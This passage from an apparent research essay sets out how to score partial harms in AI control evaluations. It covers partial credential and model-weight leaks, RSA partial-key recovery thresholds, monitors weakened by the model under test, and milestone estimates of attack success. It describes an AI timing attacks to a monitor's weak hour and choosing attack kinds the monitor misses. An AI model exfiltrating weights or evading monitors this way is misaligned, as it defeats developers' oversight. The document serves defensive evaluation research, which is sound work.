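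None of these studies graded attacks in a control evaluation, where model judges' known tendency to avoid the ends of a scale could be especially damaging. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies that found this tendency. In the earlier example of 100 attacks on ten credentials, 80 runs leaked nothing and the average harm was 0.064. A judge that gave each of those 80 runs 0.05 instead of zero would raise the average to 0.104. Marking the four complete leaks at 0.9 instead of 1 would lower it by only 0.004. Small errors on failed attacks therefore matter more here than larger errors on successful ones, because there are so many more failures. A gate would easily remove most of this error. A program would first check whether any credential leaked, and the judge would grade only the runs in which one did.

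## How much harm does a partial leak of credentials or model weights do?

After confirming a leak, evaluators still have to decide how much harm it does. Scoring a leak by the share that got out is rarely right for credentials or model weights, though it is the easiest rule. The harm from leaked credentials depends mostly on which ones leaked and how long they kept working. A partial copy of a model's weights can be nearly useless even when it contains most of the file.

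### What each credential opens

Take a system with ten keys. Nine are read-only, and each opens one store of routine logs, whose exposure would do 1 unit of harm. The tenth is an administrator key. Whoever holds it can read all nine stores, change anything and lock the owners out, which would do 100 units. (All the numbers about credentials here are invented.)

| What leaks | Share of the keys | Harm |
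|---|---|---|
| The nine read-only keys | 90% | 9 |
| The administrator key | 10% | 100 |
| All ten | 100% | 100 |

The smaller leak does eleven times the harm of the larger one. Giving each key its own weight would fix most of the problem, but the weights would add up to 109 when the real total is 100, because the read-only keys are worth nothing to someone who already has the administrator key. Keys can also be worth more together than separately, as when a system needs two keys at once and either one alone is worth nothing.

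So the harm depends on which keys leak together, and ten keys can form 1,024 different sets. Evaluators can avoid scoring every set by listing the systems each key opens and scoring the ones a given leak exposes. The list also helps them avoid judging a key by its label, since a read-only key to medical records may matter far more than an administrator key to a test server.

Time matters as well. A leaked key stops being useful when its owner revokes it, and how much harm that prevents depends on how fast the attacker works. A simple model is

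h(T) = V × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

where V is the harm if nobody ever revokes the key, T is the time until someone does, and τ is the attacker's pace. After a time τ, the attacker has done about 63% of the harm. The table compares a leak revoked after an hour with one that nobody notices for 30 days.

| Key and attacker | Revoked after an hour | Unnoticed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator key, fast attacker (τ = 30 minutes) | 86 | 100 |
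| Administrator key, slow attacker (τ = 10 days) | 0.4 | 95 |
| One read-only key, slow attacker (τ = 10 days) | 0.004 | 0.95 |

If the attacker is slow, how quickly a leaked key is revoked matters more than how much access it gives. An administrator key revoked within the hour then does less than half the harm of a read-only key that stays live for a month. Revoking a key within an hour is too late if the attacker is fast, and it is probably more prudent to assume a fast attacker because an AI model can act within seconds.

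In the two-part formula for harm, quick revocation does little to reduce the immediate damage but can remove most of the added chance of something worse. A test run usually ends soon after the leak, so evaluators can't get T from its log. They would have to get it from the developer's records of how long earlier leaks went unnoticed, or from drills.

### Gain functions

Quantitative information flow, a field of computer science that measures how much of a secret a system gives away, has a general method for valuing partial leaks. The field first aimed for no leakage at all, as the cryptographers did. But *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) explains that some leakage is unavoidable in practice, so researchers turned to measuring it.

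Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced the tool for this. A gain function g(w, x) gives the attacker's benefit from making the guess w when the secret is x. The identity function rewards only the whole secret:

g(w, x) = 1 if w = x, and 0 otherwise.

Other gain functions reward a guess that is close to the secret, gets part of it right, or identifies some property of it. The attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain,

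V = max over w of Σ π(x) g(w, x)

where π(x) is the probability that the secret is x. The leakage is the ratio of V after the leak to V before it. (The papers usually take the logarithm of this ratio.)

Suppose the secret is a two-digit code, 00, 01, 10 or 11, with all four equally likely, and the first digit leaks. Under the identity function, V is 0.25 before the leak, because any guess has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, and 0.5 afterwards, because only two codes remain possible. Suppose instead that each correct digit earns half a point. Before the leak, the attacker has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing each digit, so V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. After the leak, the attacker knows the first digit and still has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing the second, so V is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

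The next table adds two more gain functions for the same leak.

| What earns a gain | V before | V after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole code, in one guess | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
| The whole code, within two guesses | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Half a point for each correct digit | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| The second digit only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Suppose an attacker learns one digit of a two-digit binary code. The leak is useless if the attacker can't get or guess the other digit, but two guesses are enough to find the whole code. A lock that shuts after one wrong guess can therefore reduce the harm of a leak that has already happened.

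The identity function in the first row and a binary win condition both reward only complete success, but they score this leak differently. A win condition depends on whether the attacker has the whole code at the end of the run, so here it would record a failure. The identity function uses the chance that the attacker's best next guess is right, so the leak counts for the 25 percentage points it adds to that chance. This increase is also the later-harm term in the two-part formula.

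Whatever g an evaluator chooses, this leak can at most double the attacker's expected gain, as long as no gain is negative. Without the leak, the attacker could guess the first digit, be right half the time, and then act as if it had leaked. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proves a more general limit of this sort, showing that maximal leakage is an upper bound for a related family of gain functions. The limit applies to the ratio between expected gain with the leak and without it, but an evaluator who wants expected harm needs the difference, because doubling a one-in-a-million chance matters much less than doubling a 40% chance.

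Gain functions also apply to credentials. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) notes that an adversary may value some secrets, such as the administrator key, more than others. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) includes an attacker who earns a reward for each correct guess, which is the proportional rule. But the method measures the attacker's gain, which can be quite different from the owner's loss. For example, someone who deletes the only copy of a file may gain nothing. For a control evaluation, g should therefore give the harm that follows from the attacker's best action, whoever benefits.

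### When part of a key is enough

Sometimes only part of a single key leaks. If the key is a random string, the attacker can't work out the missing part from the known part and has to guess it. At a million guesses a second, trying every possibility would take more than 500,000 years with half of a 128-bit key missing, but less than five minutes with 28 bits missing. So even for a random key, harm stays near zero as more of the key leaks, then rises suddenly once guessing becomes feasible.

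Keys with mathematical structure can reach that point much earlier. The standard example is RSA, a widely used system in which the public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. In 1996 Don Coppersmith showed that anyone who knows the top or bottom half of one prime's bits can efficiently compute the rest. An earlier method by Rivest and Shamir needed two thirds. Dividing N by one prime gives the other, so a quarter of the two primes' bits can be enough to recover both.

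Boneh, Durfee and Frankel (1998), in *An attack on RSA given a small fraction of the private key*, proved a similar result for the private exponent, the secret number the owner uses to decrypt. When the public exponent is small, as it nearly always is in practice, a quarter of the private exponent's bits can give the whole key. Heninger and Shacham (2009), in *Reconstructing RSA Private Keys from Random Key Bits*, considered an attacker who knows bits scattered at random across the whole stored key, which holds five related secret numbers. The table lists their fractions alongside those in *Survey*, a 2024 review of such results by De Micheli and Heninger.

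| Known part of an RSA key | Fraction that suffices |
|---|---|
| Top or bottom bits of one prime | 50% |
| Lowest bits of the private exponent | 25% |
| Highest bits of the private exponent | Not sufficient |
| Random bits of all five secret numbers | 27% |
| Random bits of both primes and the private exponent | 42% |
| Random bits of both primes | 57% (Heninger and Shacham) or 50% (De Micheli and Heninger) |

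The second and third rows show most clearly why a leak shouldn't be scored by the share of the secret it exposes. When the public exponent is small, anyone with the public key can already narrow the top half of the private exponent to a short list of candidates. Leaking that half therefore reveals almost nothing new, but an attacker who gets the bottom quarter can recover the whole private exponent.

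Heninger and Shacham found a sharp threshold. When more than about 27% of the bits are known, the expected number of candidate keys to examine grows roughly in proportion to the key's length, and below that it grows exponentially. Their formula, 2 − 2^(4/5), gives a slightly lower figure of 25.9%. The analysis rests on an unproven assumption, which their experiments supported. They stress that the threshold is specific to their method, and they suspect that better methods would need fewer bits. An evaluator should therefore treat 27% as known to be enough to recover a key, but should not assume that a 20% leak is harmless.

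According to May (2022), schemes based on discrete logarithms, another common foundation for public keys, appear to resist this kind of exposure. Several newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers do not, contrary to what many people believed. Because schemes vary so much, the simplest cautious rule is to score any substantial leak of a structured key as a leak of the whole key.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) reports a much later threshold for models with hidden knowledge that only a secret key unlocks. With the full key, the test model reproduced 400 invented biographies perfectly. With a random 90% of the key, its accuracy was still close to zero. The scoring may explain part of this sharp drop, because the researchers counted only exact matches. If a model had an independent 70% chance of getting each of ten words right, it would get all ten right less than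 3% of the time, and an exact-match score would hide most of its knowledge.

### What a fragment of a model can do

Most language models are a stack of layers, each processing the output of the one before. The closest evidence about incomplete weight files comes from pruning, in which researchers delete layers to make a model smaller or faster and then measure what it can still do. Pruning results probably overstate the value of a stolen fragment, because researchers delete the layers the model can best spare, whereas an interrupted copy lacks whatever the attacker had not yet copied.

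*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) gives some idea of how much it matters which layers are missing. It compares ways of removing an eighth of a model's layers by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing three different random selections of layers from a Mistral model gave perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7. Removing layers from the end, which most closely resembles a file that stops early, gave 62 on Mistral and 2,467 on a Qwen model.

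The arrangement of the missing layers also matters, but its effect differs between models. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports results for LLaDA-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. With eight non-adjacent layers skipped, the model kept 94% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 60% on a programming test. When the skipped layers could be adjacent, it kept only 40% and 8%. *Six Layers Less* (2026) suggests that Whisper, a speech-recognition model, may show the opposite pattern, with one large gap doing less damage than several small ones. In the same work, errors rose abruptly when the researchers removed a seventh layer.

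Losses from missing layers also tend to compound. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing one, two and three layers from GPT-2 Medium, which has 24, raised perplexity by 5.1%, 11.8% and 22.3%. The effects of removing the three layers separately add up to only 17.0%.

How much ability a model keeps after losing part of its weights depends heavily on the task. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it on answers from the intact model. The retrained model kept about 91% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required a written-out solution. They then retrained pruned versions of three models under more favourable conditions, using training data that closely matched the test.

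| Model | GSM8K score when intact | Best score after pruning and repair | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% | 25% |

Before the repair, the pruned Qwen and Llama models were nearly useless, scoring 2.1% and 0.9%. Most of their later ability came from a repair that relied on the complete model. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a published model that had lost half its layers and was then trained further on about 94 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It kept 49% of the GSM8K score, but its training differed too much from theirs for a direct comparison.

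Removing layers from a model can damage its long reasoning sooner than its general knowledge. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only gradually, but its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that need thousands of words of reasoning, collapsed after they removed a single layer and was near zero once they had removed 10%. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples did not restore the lost ability, though the researchers leave open whether large-scale retraining could.

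Multiple-choice scores can also make a fragment of a model look more capable than it is, because guessing earns points. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports WinoGrande scores of 71.1%, 69.7% and 54.4% for three ways of removing a quarter of a Llama model. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so the lowest score is barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Two older papers hid some of a model's weights instead of removing whole layers. In *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022), hiding the largest 10% of the weights in a small image classifier cut its accuracy from about 0.8 to at most 0.44. Random guessing would give 0.1, so someone with the other 90% of the weights had at most about half of the model's accuracy above chance. With more than 20% hidden, the remaining weights gave no significant advantage. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) withheld part of every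 layer of Llama-3-8B and tried to relearn the missing parts from the model's outputs. The rebuilt model had a perplexity of 256.62, against 12.72 for the original.

A fragment of model weights may save its holder money even if it doesn't work. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) found that having the lower layers of a small image classifier reduced the cost of training an equivalent one. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) estimates that the cost of rebuilding a locked copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, would be "not negligible" compared with that of training a comparable model from scratch.

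A partial copy of a model's weights saves money only for an attacker who can pay for the rest of the training. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and a fragment of its weights would let an attacker finish the job for $60 million. The fragment is worth $40 million to a rival company or a government, but nothing to a criminal group with $1 million. An evaluator who scores a partial copy therefore has to state which attacker the developer is worried about.

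Most of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest current models may have more redundancy.

### Three harm curves

These findings help in choosing the shape of a harm function h(s), where s is the share that leaked. A linear function sets h(s) = s, a threshold function jumps from 0 to 1 at some value of s, and a saturating function, such as h(s) = 1 − (1 − s)⁴, rises steeply at first and then levels off.

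| Share leaked | Linear | Threshold at 80% | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 |

A 40% leak scores between 0 and 0.87, depending on the curve. The linear curve fits separate items of similar value, such as the records of unrelated customers, where each exposed record harms one more person by about the same amount. It has little support beyond such cases, and neither the results on keys nor those on pruning are linear.

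The evidence for a threshold is strongest for structured keys, where it can be shown mathematically. For credentials, a list of what each one gives access to shows whether the first leak exposes most of the system, as a saturating curve assumes.

Scoring a partial leak of weights seems to require a combination of curve shapes. Capability is close to zero for small fragments, rises somewhere in the upper part of the range, and on some tasks levels off before the copy is complete. The last few layers add little to MMLU scores, but AIME24 scores are still near zero with 90% of the layers present. Serious misuse of a stolen model would probably need long chains of correct steps, so AIME24 is the better guide, and a threshold close to the full file is a reasonable approximation of the harm. If so, the score of a 40% copy should come almost entirely from the training cost it saves and the chance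 that the attacker gets the rest.

### Adding up leaks across runs

Evaluators can easily miss that last chance when they score each run separately, as with the credentials that leaked one a day. If ten runs each copy 10% of a weight file, all ten count as failures under either a win condition that requires the whole file or a threshold curve, yet the attacker may now have the entire model.

Adding up the scores doesn't solve this, because the harm depends on everything the attacker holds at the end. If Lᵢ is what leaked in run i, evaluators should pool the leaks first and apply the harm function afterwards:

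total harm = h(L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ)

The symbol ∪ means that anything leaked twice counts once, so for a file divided into ten equal parts, the result depends on which parts the runs copied.

| What each of ten runs copies | Share of the file held at the end | Wins recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The same part every time | 10% | 0 |
| A part chosen at random | 65% on average | 0 |
| A different part every time | 100% | 0 |

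An attacker that chose parts at random would need about 29 runs on average to complete the file, while one that kept track of what it had copied would need ten. Test runs normally start afresh, so a model may copy the first part each time, even though in real use it could continue where it left off. Evaluators can link runs so that the attacker keeps its progress, or cautiously assume that no two runs copy the same part.

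Less obviously, pieces of information that reveal nothing about a secret separately can reveal it together. Kawamoto and colleagues describe a system with two outputs and a secret that is a single bit, 0 or 1. The first output is a random bit, and the second shows whether that bit matches the secret. An attacker who sees only one output has a 50% chance of guessing the secret, but one who sees both can work it out with certainty. If the two outputs leaked in different runs, scoring each run separately would show no leak in either.

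The effect also occurs without such a contrived link. In another of their examples, the attacker already believes with 90% confidence that the secret is 1, and each observation is correct 90% of the time. A single observation can't improve the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, so it leaks nothing. Two independent observations raise that chance to 97.2%, because the attacker will guess 0 if both indicate 0. Kawamoto and colleagues derive an upper limit on the total leakage of independent observations, but it can be very loose. In this example, it allows a ninefold increase in the attacker's chance, while the true increase is 8%.

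Pooling also avoids counting the same administrator key three times when it leaks in three runs. Summing the runs would be right only if the owners repaired the damage and issued a new key after each leak.

Safeguards can also act between runs. Suppose they catch the attacker in 20% of runs, and the first catch ends the whole attempt. The chance of getting through ten runs is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the expected harm from completed copies is 0.11 per series of ten runs. Under a per-run win condition, the score would be zero. Replacing credentials can stop the attacker even if nobody detects the theft. Someone who needs ten keys and steals one a month will never have ten working keys at once if the owners change every key weekly. With weights, discovering the theft can stop the attacker from copying the rest of the file, but it can't take back the parts already copied. Evaluators can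 make these calculations only if the log records which keys or parts of the file leaked in each run, and when.

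## How should a weakened monitor be scored?

A weakened monitor does almost all its harm through the later attacks it misses. To score that harm, evaluators have to measure how much worse the monitor has become and work out what an attacker could do as a result.

### What a lower detection rate allows

Let d be the monitor's detection rate, the share of attacks it flags. (This d is unrelated to the d(s) in the two-part harm formula.)

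Suppose the developer ends the deployment at the first detection, and every attack has the same independent chance of being the one that gets caught. The chance that exactly k attacks go undetected first is (1 − d)ᵏ × d, so the expected number of undetected attacks is

(1 − d)/d

At a detection rate of 0.95, this comes to 0.053, or one undetected attack for every 19 deployments. At 0.80, it comes to 0.25, or one for every four. The 15-point drop raises the number almost fivefold, but it doesn't count as a success under a win condition of "monitor disabled", because the monitor still runs and catches four attacks in five.

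The same fall has different effects on better and worse monitors.

| Detection rate | Undetected attacks before | Undetected attacks after | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 19 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 to 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 to 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.9 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 | 2.33 | 5.67 | 2.4 | 3.33 |

The ratio is largest for the best monitor, but the worst monitor lets through the most extra attacks. If each undetected attack does about the same harm, the increase in expected harm is roughly proportional to the last column, so a ratio such as "almost fivefold" is a poor score by itself.

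The result also depends on what the developer does after a detection. If a detection stops only that attack and the model makes 20 attempts regardless, the expected number of undetected attacks rises from 1 to 4. The ratio is slightly smaller than before, but the weakening now adds three undetected attacks instead of a fifth of one.

Some objectives need several undetected attacks in a row. If one undetected attack is enough, the chance of full harm before the first detection rises from 0.05 to 0.20, so the weakening gets a partial-harm weight of 0.15. If the attacker needs three, the chance rises from 0.05³ (about 0.0001) to 0.20³ (0.008), and the weight is below 0.01. Evaluators therefore can't assign a fixed weight to a 15-point fall in the detection rate without specifying the attacker's objective.

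### Why overall accuracy can hide the loss

Honest actions normally far outnumber attacks, so a developer has to run a monitor at a low false-alarm rate, meaning it flags only a small share of honest actions. If 100 of 10,000 actions are attacks, a monitor that flags 1% of the honest ones raises 99 false alarms.

| Monitor | Attacks missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (d = 0.95) | 5 | 99 | 98.96% |
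| Weakened (d = 0.80) | 20 | 99 | 98.81% |
| Flags nothing | 100 | 0 | 99.00% |

The weakened monitor lets through four times as many attacks as the original, but its accuracy is only 0.15 percentage points lower, and a monitor that flags nothing is more accurate than either.

Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest action. AUC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, but it averages over every false-alarm rate, including many that no developer would accept. False-alarm rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. Suppose the intact and weakened monitors differ as before at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but both detect 97% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5% and perform identically above that. If straight lines join these points on the curve, weakening the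 monitor lowers AUC only from 0.979 to 0.975.

Evaluators can avoid both problems by fixing the false-alarm rate first and comparing detection rates at that rate. A monitor that has started to flag more honest actions will then need a stricter threshold, and the weakening will show up as a lower detection rate. But a developer who hasn't noticed the weakening won't adjust the threshold, so the score should also use the detection and false-alarm rates at the old threshold.

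### Precursors to a nuclear accident

Nuclear regulators have long scored damage to safeguards. A backup generator that fails its monthly test hurts nobody, but the reactor is in more danger until someone repairs the generator. In 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to measure that danger. Its analysts look for precursors, which are events that could have damaged the reactor core if more had gone wrong.

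The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives two scores. If a possible accident has begun, for instance because the plant has lost its outside power supply, analysts estimate the conditional probability that core damage follows. If a safeguard has degraded but nothing has put it to the test, they estimate the increase in probability:

increase = P(core damage | safeguard degraded) − P(core damage | safeguard working)

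Both probabilities cover the period during which the safeguard was degraded. The programme then sorts the scores into overlapping groups.

| Score | Group |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) or more | Precursor |
| 10⁻⁴ or more | Important precursor |
| 10⁻³ or more | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

For accidents that have begun, the lowest threshold is higher at some plants. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant that scored 6 × 10⁻⁶ but did not count as a precursor, because the threshold there was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

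In February 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant found a cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Only the stainless-steel cladding still held the coolant in over an area of about 16.5 square inches. Later that year, the operator found that debris could have blocked the emergency sump, from which pumps draw water after a leak, and wrecked the high-pressure pumps. No core damage had occurred. In its *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), the NRC estimated that these problems raised the probability of core damage over one year by 6 × 10⁻³, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

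Most of that score came from one sequence, a large leak followed by a sump failure. Multiplying the NRC's inputs shows roughly how the two faults combined.

| Fault | Chance of a large leak in a year | Chance that the sump then fails for good | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged head only | 0.03 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Degraded sump only | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.16 | 4.8 × 10⁻³ |

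In this sequence, the two faults together scored about 2,000 times the sum of their separate scores. Including other sequences narrows the gap; the NRC put the damaged head alone above 10⁻⁴. Safeguards in an AI protocol can back each other up in the same way. An evaluator who scores a weakened monitor with everything else intact, and then a weakened human audit with the monitor intact, may miss nearly all of the danger of losing both.

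The NRC's records also show why counting precursors isn't enough. The agency identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Likewise, a protocol whose monitor is slightly weakened many times could be safer than one whose monitor is severely weakened once.

### Criticisms of the method

A precursor score depends on a model of everything that could happen next. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, argues that the method needs mature risk models and complete reporting. Nuclear plants must report precursor events by law, and the NRC has inspectors at every site. Even so, in 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out internal fires or floods, so analysts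 must judge those risks separately.

Changes in the method also make scores hard to compare over time. Sattison warns against inferring overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because the models and the rules for selecting events kept changing. The NRC takes the long decline in precursors as a sign that plants have become safer, but adds that the data should be only one input to that conclusion. AI evaluators would have the same problem if they revised their estimate of P(full | s) between evaluating two protocols. They should rescore the older runs with the new estimate before comparing the protocols.

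A single figure can look more certain than it is. The NRC did not calculate an uncertainty distribution for Davis-Besse because its methods for estimating leaks and sump failures didn't produce one, so it varied the assumptions instead. With the damaged head, different assumptions about the sump moved the result from the middle of the 10⁻³ range to the high end of the 10⁻² range. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) write that people often overlook the consequences of the assumptions behind core damage frequency, which regulators treat as a constant.

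Using core damage as the final harm is also open to criticism. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that nuclear risk assessments considered only the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. A monitor usually guards against several harms, such as weight theft and sabotage of research. Scoring a weakened monitor only by the added chance of theft would similarly leave out the other harms.

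### What changes when the threat adapts

Evaluators can likewise score damage to a safeguard by how much it raises the chance of full harm, even if no harm has followed. Unlike the NRC, which can't cause reactor accidents to check its estimates, they can check theirs by experiment. A red team can run the same large number of attacks against the intact monitor and the weakened one in a test environment, then compare the results.

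The NRC's thresholds don't apply to control evaluations. A control evaluation assumes that the model attacks, so an increase of 0.15 is conditional on an attack. If the chance of an attack during deployment were one in 10,000, the unconditional increase would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Even with that adjustment, there would be no particular reason to use a threshold chosen for core damage to judge stolen credentials.

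The timing of attacks is a bigger problem. Ice storms occur whether or not a backup generator is working, so halving the generator's downtime roughly halves the danger. If a monitor is weak for one hour in a 1,000-hour deployment, an attack at a random moment has a 0.1% chance of falling within that hour. But a model that caused the weakness may know exactly when to attack, which would raise the chance to close to 100%. A score weighted by time could therefore be too low by a factor of up to 1,000.

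Attackers can also choose which kind of attack to use. Suppose a test uses five kinds equally often, and the weakened monitor still catches 95% of four kinds but only 20% of the fifth. Its average detection rate is again 0.80, so the formula predicts 0.25 undetected attacks before the first detection. An attacker who knows about the gap and uses only the fifth kind can expect four, 16 times as many. The average is a fair estimate for an attacker who doesn't know which kind the monitor misses, so the true number probably lies between the two. The red team should be free to change its attacks after the weakening, because replaying the old ones measures only how the monitor handles an attacker who hasn't noticed the gap.

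The nuclear programme provides little evidence on this point because it does not evaluate security-related reports. In 2024, the NRC ruled a security finding at the Millstone plant out of scope because the finding was not associated with an increased risk of core damage.

### Counting the same harm twice

If evaluators score both the weakening of a monitor and the attacks that it later misses, they can count the same harm twice.

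In each of 100 hypothetical deployments, the model weakens the monitor and then makes one attack that does full harm if undetected. Weakening the monitor lowers its detection rate from 0.95 to 0.80, so 20 attacks should succeed instead of 5. If each success counts as 1 unit of harm, the correct total is 20. The table shows four ways of calculating the total.

| What the evaluator adds together | Weakening | Later attacks | Total |
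|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes only | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Change in P(full \| s), plus attacks on the intact monitor | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All of P(full \| s), plus attacks on the intact monitor | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Change in P(full \| s), plus attacks on the weakened monitor | 15 | 20 | 35 |

The first method works when each run continues to the end. The second is for evaluators who test the weakening and the final attack in separate runs. It gives the right total because it credits the weakening with only the 15 successes it adds, while the test of the intact monitor accounts for the 5 that would have happened anyway. The third method counts those 5 twice. The fourth makes a larger error by counting the 15 extra successes twice, once as a forecast and again as outcomes. Scoring only the change therefore does not prevent double counting if the later attacks already include its effect.

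The NRC has to make similar corrections. Its plant models include a small average chance that a generator is out for maintenance. Suppose one generator is broken for 15 days and the other is known to be out for maintenance during 7 of them. NRC analysts set the chance of maintenance to 1 for those 7 days and to 0 for the other 8, then add the increases in risk from the two periods. Leaving the model's average chance in place for the 8 days would count some maintenance twice.

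When a reactor shuts down while a safeguard is degraded, analysts calculate both of the programme's scores and keep the higher one. Applying that rule to each run of a control evaluation would give the wrong answer. In the example, the 20 successful runs would score 1 and the 80 failed runs would keep their 0.15 for the weakened monitor, for a total of 32. The NRC is comparing two probabilities, whereas the outcome of a finished run is already known. Once the monitor has caught the only later attack, weakening it no longer adds any chance of success and should score zero.

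In longer deployments, some of the danger may remain when the run ends. If a test covers three later attacks but the real deployment would allow ten, evaluators can score those three by their outcomes and add the change in P(full | s) for the other seven. They should count any of those seven only if the deployment would still be going and the developer would not yet have repaired the monitor.

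## Does partial success predict full success?

One way to estimate how much a partial success adds to the chance of full harm is to record how far attacks get. The main argument for scoring partial progress is that these records might let evaluators foresee full success before anyone has seen it.

Suppose an attack has 50 steps, each with the same chance of success, and ends at the first step that fails.

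| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 18 | 8% |
| 99% | 39 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49 | 95% |

If an evaluator ran the attack ten times, the chance of seeing no full success would be 95% at the 90% level and 45% at the 95% level. Under a win condition, both attackers would often score zero, although one gets twice as far as the other. Counting steps would show the difference, but the count is hard to turn into a forecast, because an attacker that improves from 18 steps to 39 goes from rarely finishing to finishing most of the time.

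### Multiplying the stages

Mary Phuong, Matthew Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities*, proposed a way to turn partial progress into an estimate of full success. Their milestone method splits a task into stages, measures how often the model passes each one, and multiplies the rates:

P(full) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × …

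When evaluators test a later stage, they start the model with the earlier ones already complete. If the model has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at each of five stages, its estimated chance of full success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Multiplying the stage success rates can give a much more precise estimate than counting full successes. If evaluators test each of the five stages 100 times, the standard error of the product (the typical size of its random error) is about 0.7 percentage points. With 100 runs of the whole task, the standard error is about 1.7 points, because only about three runs succeed and a few more or fewer would change the result a lot. If each stage is a fifth of the task, the stage tests take no more work than 100 full runs.

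Evaluators can also use stage rates to estimate how much harm to assign to an unfinished attack. An attacker who has passed three of the five stages has a 25% chance of passing the other two, while one who has passed none has a 3% chance of passing all five. Passing the first three stages therefore adds 22 percentage points to the chance of full success. If those stages did no immediate damage, the attack's partial-harm weight is 0.22, below the 0.6 that counting stages would give.

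All this depends on measuring each stage under the conditions that the attacker would really face. Suppose the model starts with a good plan in half of its runs and a bad plan in the other half. With a good plan it passes each stage 80% of the time, and with a bad one 20%. An evaluator who tests every stage from a fresh start, using a prepared solution to the earlier ones, will measure 0.5 each time and report 3%. In a real run, the model keeps the same plan throughout, so its chance of finishing is

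½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.16

The stages are correlated, and the product is too low by a factor of five. The product can also be too high. If the model's untidy work on the first stage means it passes each later stage only 30% of the time, instead of the 50% measured from a clean start, its true chance of finishing is 0.4%.

Starting each stage from one of the model's own earlier runs would fix most of this, but it wouldn't account for alternative routes. Suppose that after the first stage the attacker has a 20% chance of finding a key that opens the final target directly. Its chance of full success is then 12.5%, four times the product of the five stage rates, even if those rates are exactly right.

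### A test on ten tasks

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked milestone estimates against complete runs. It used ten tasks, mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The tasks involved running code, using a terminal and solving logic and mathematics problems. The researchers chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, a choice that favours the method. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo attempted some of the easier ones.

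For each task, the researchers ran the model 100 times from start to finish and 100 times on each stage. The stage tests continued from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous stage. They then compared the product of the stage success rates with the share of start-to-finish runs that succeeded, under two definitions of success.

| What counts as solving the task | Tasks whose measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval |
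|---|---|
| Correct answers at every stage, in order, and at the end | 1 of 10 |
| Correct final answer | 7 of 10 |

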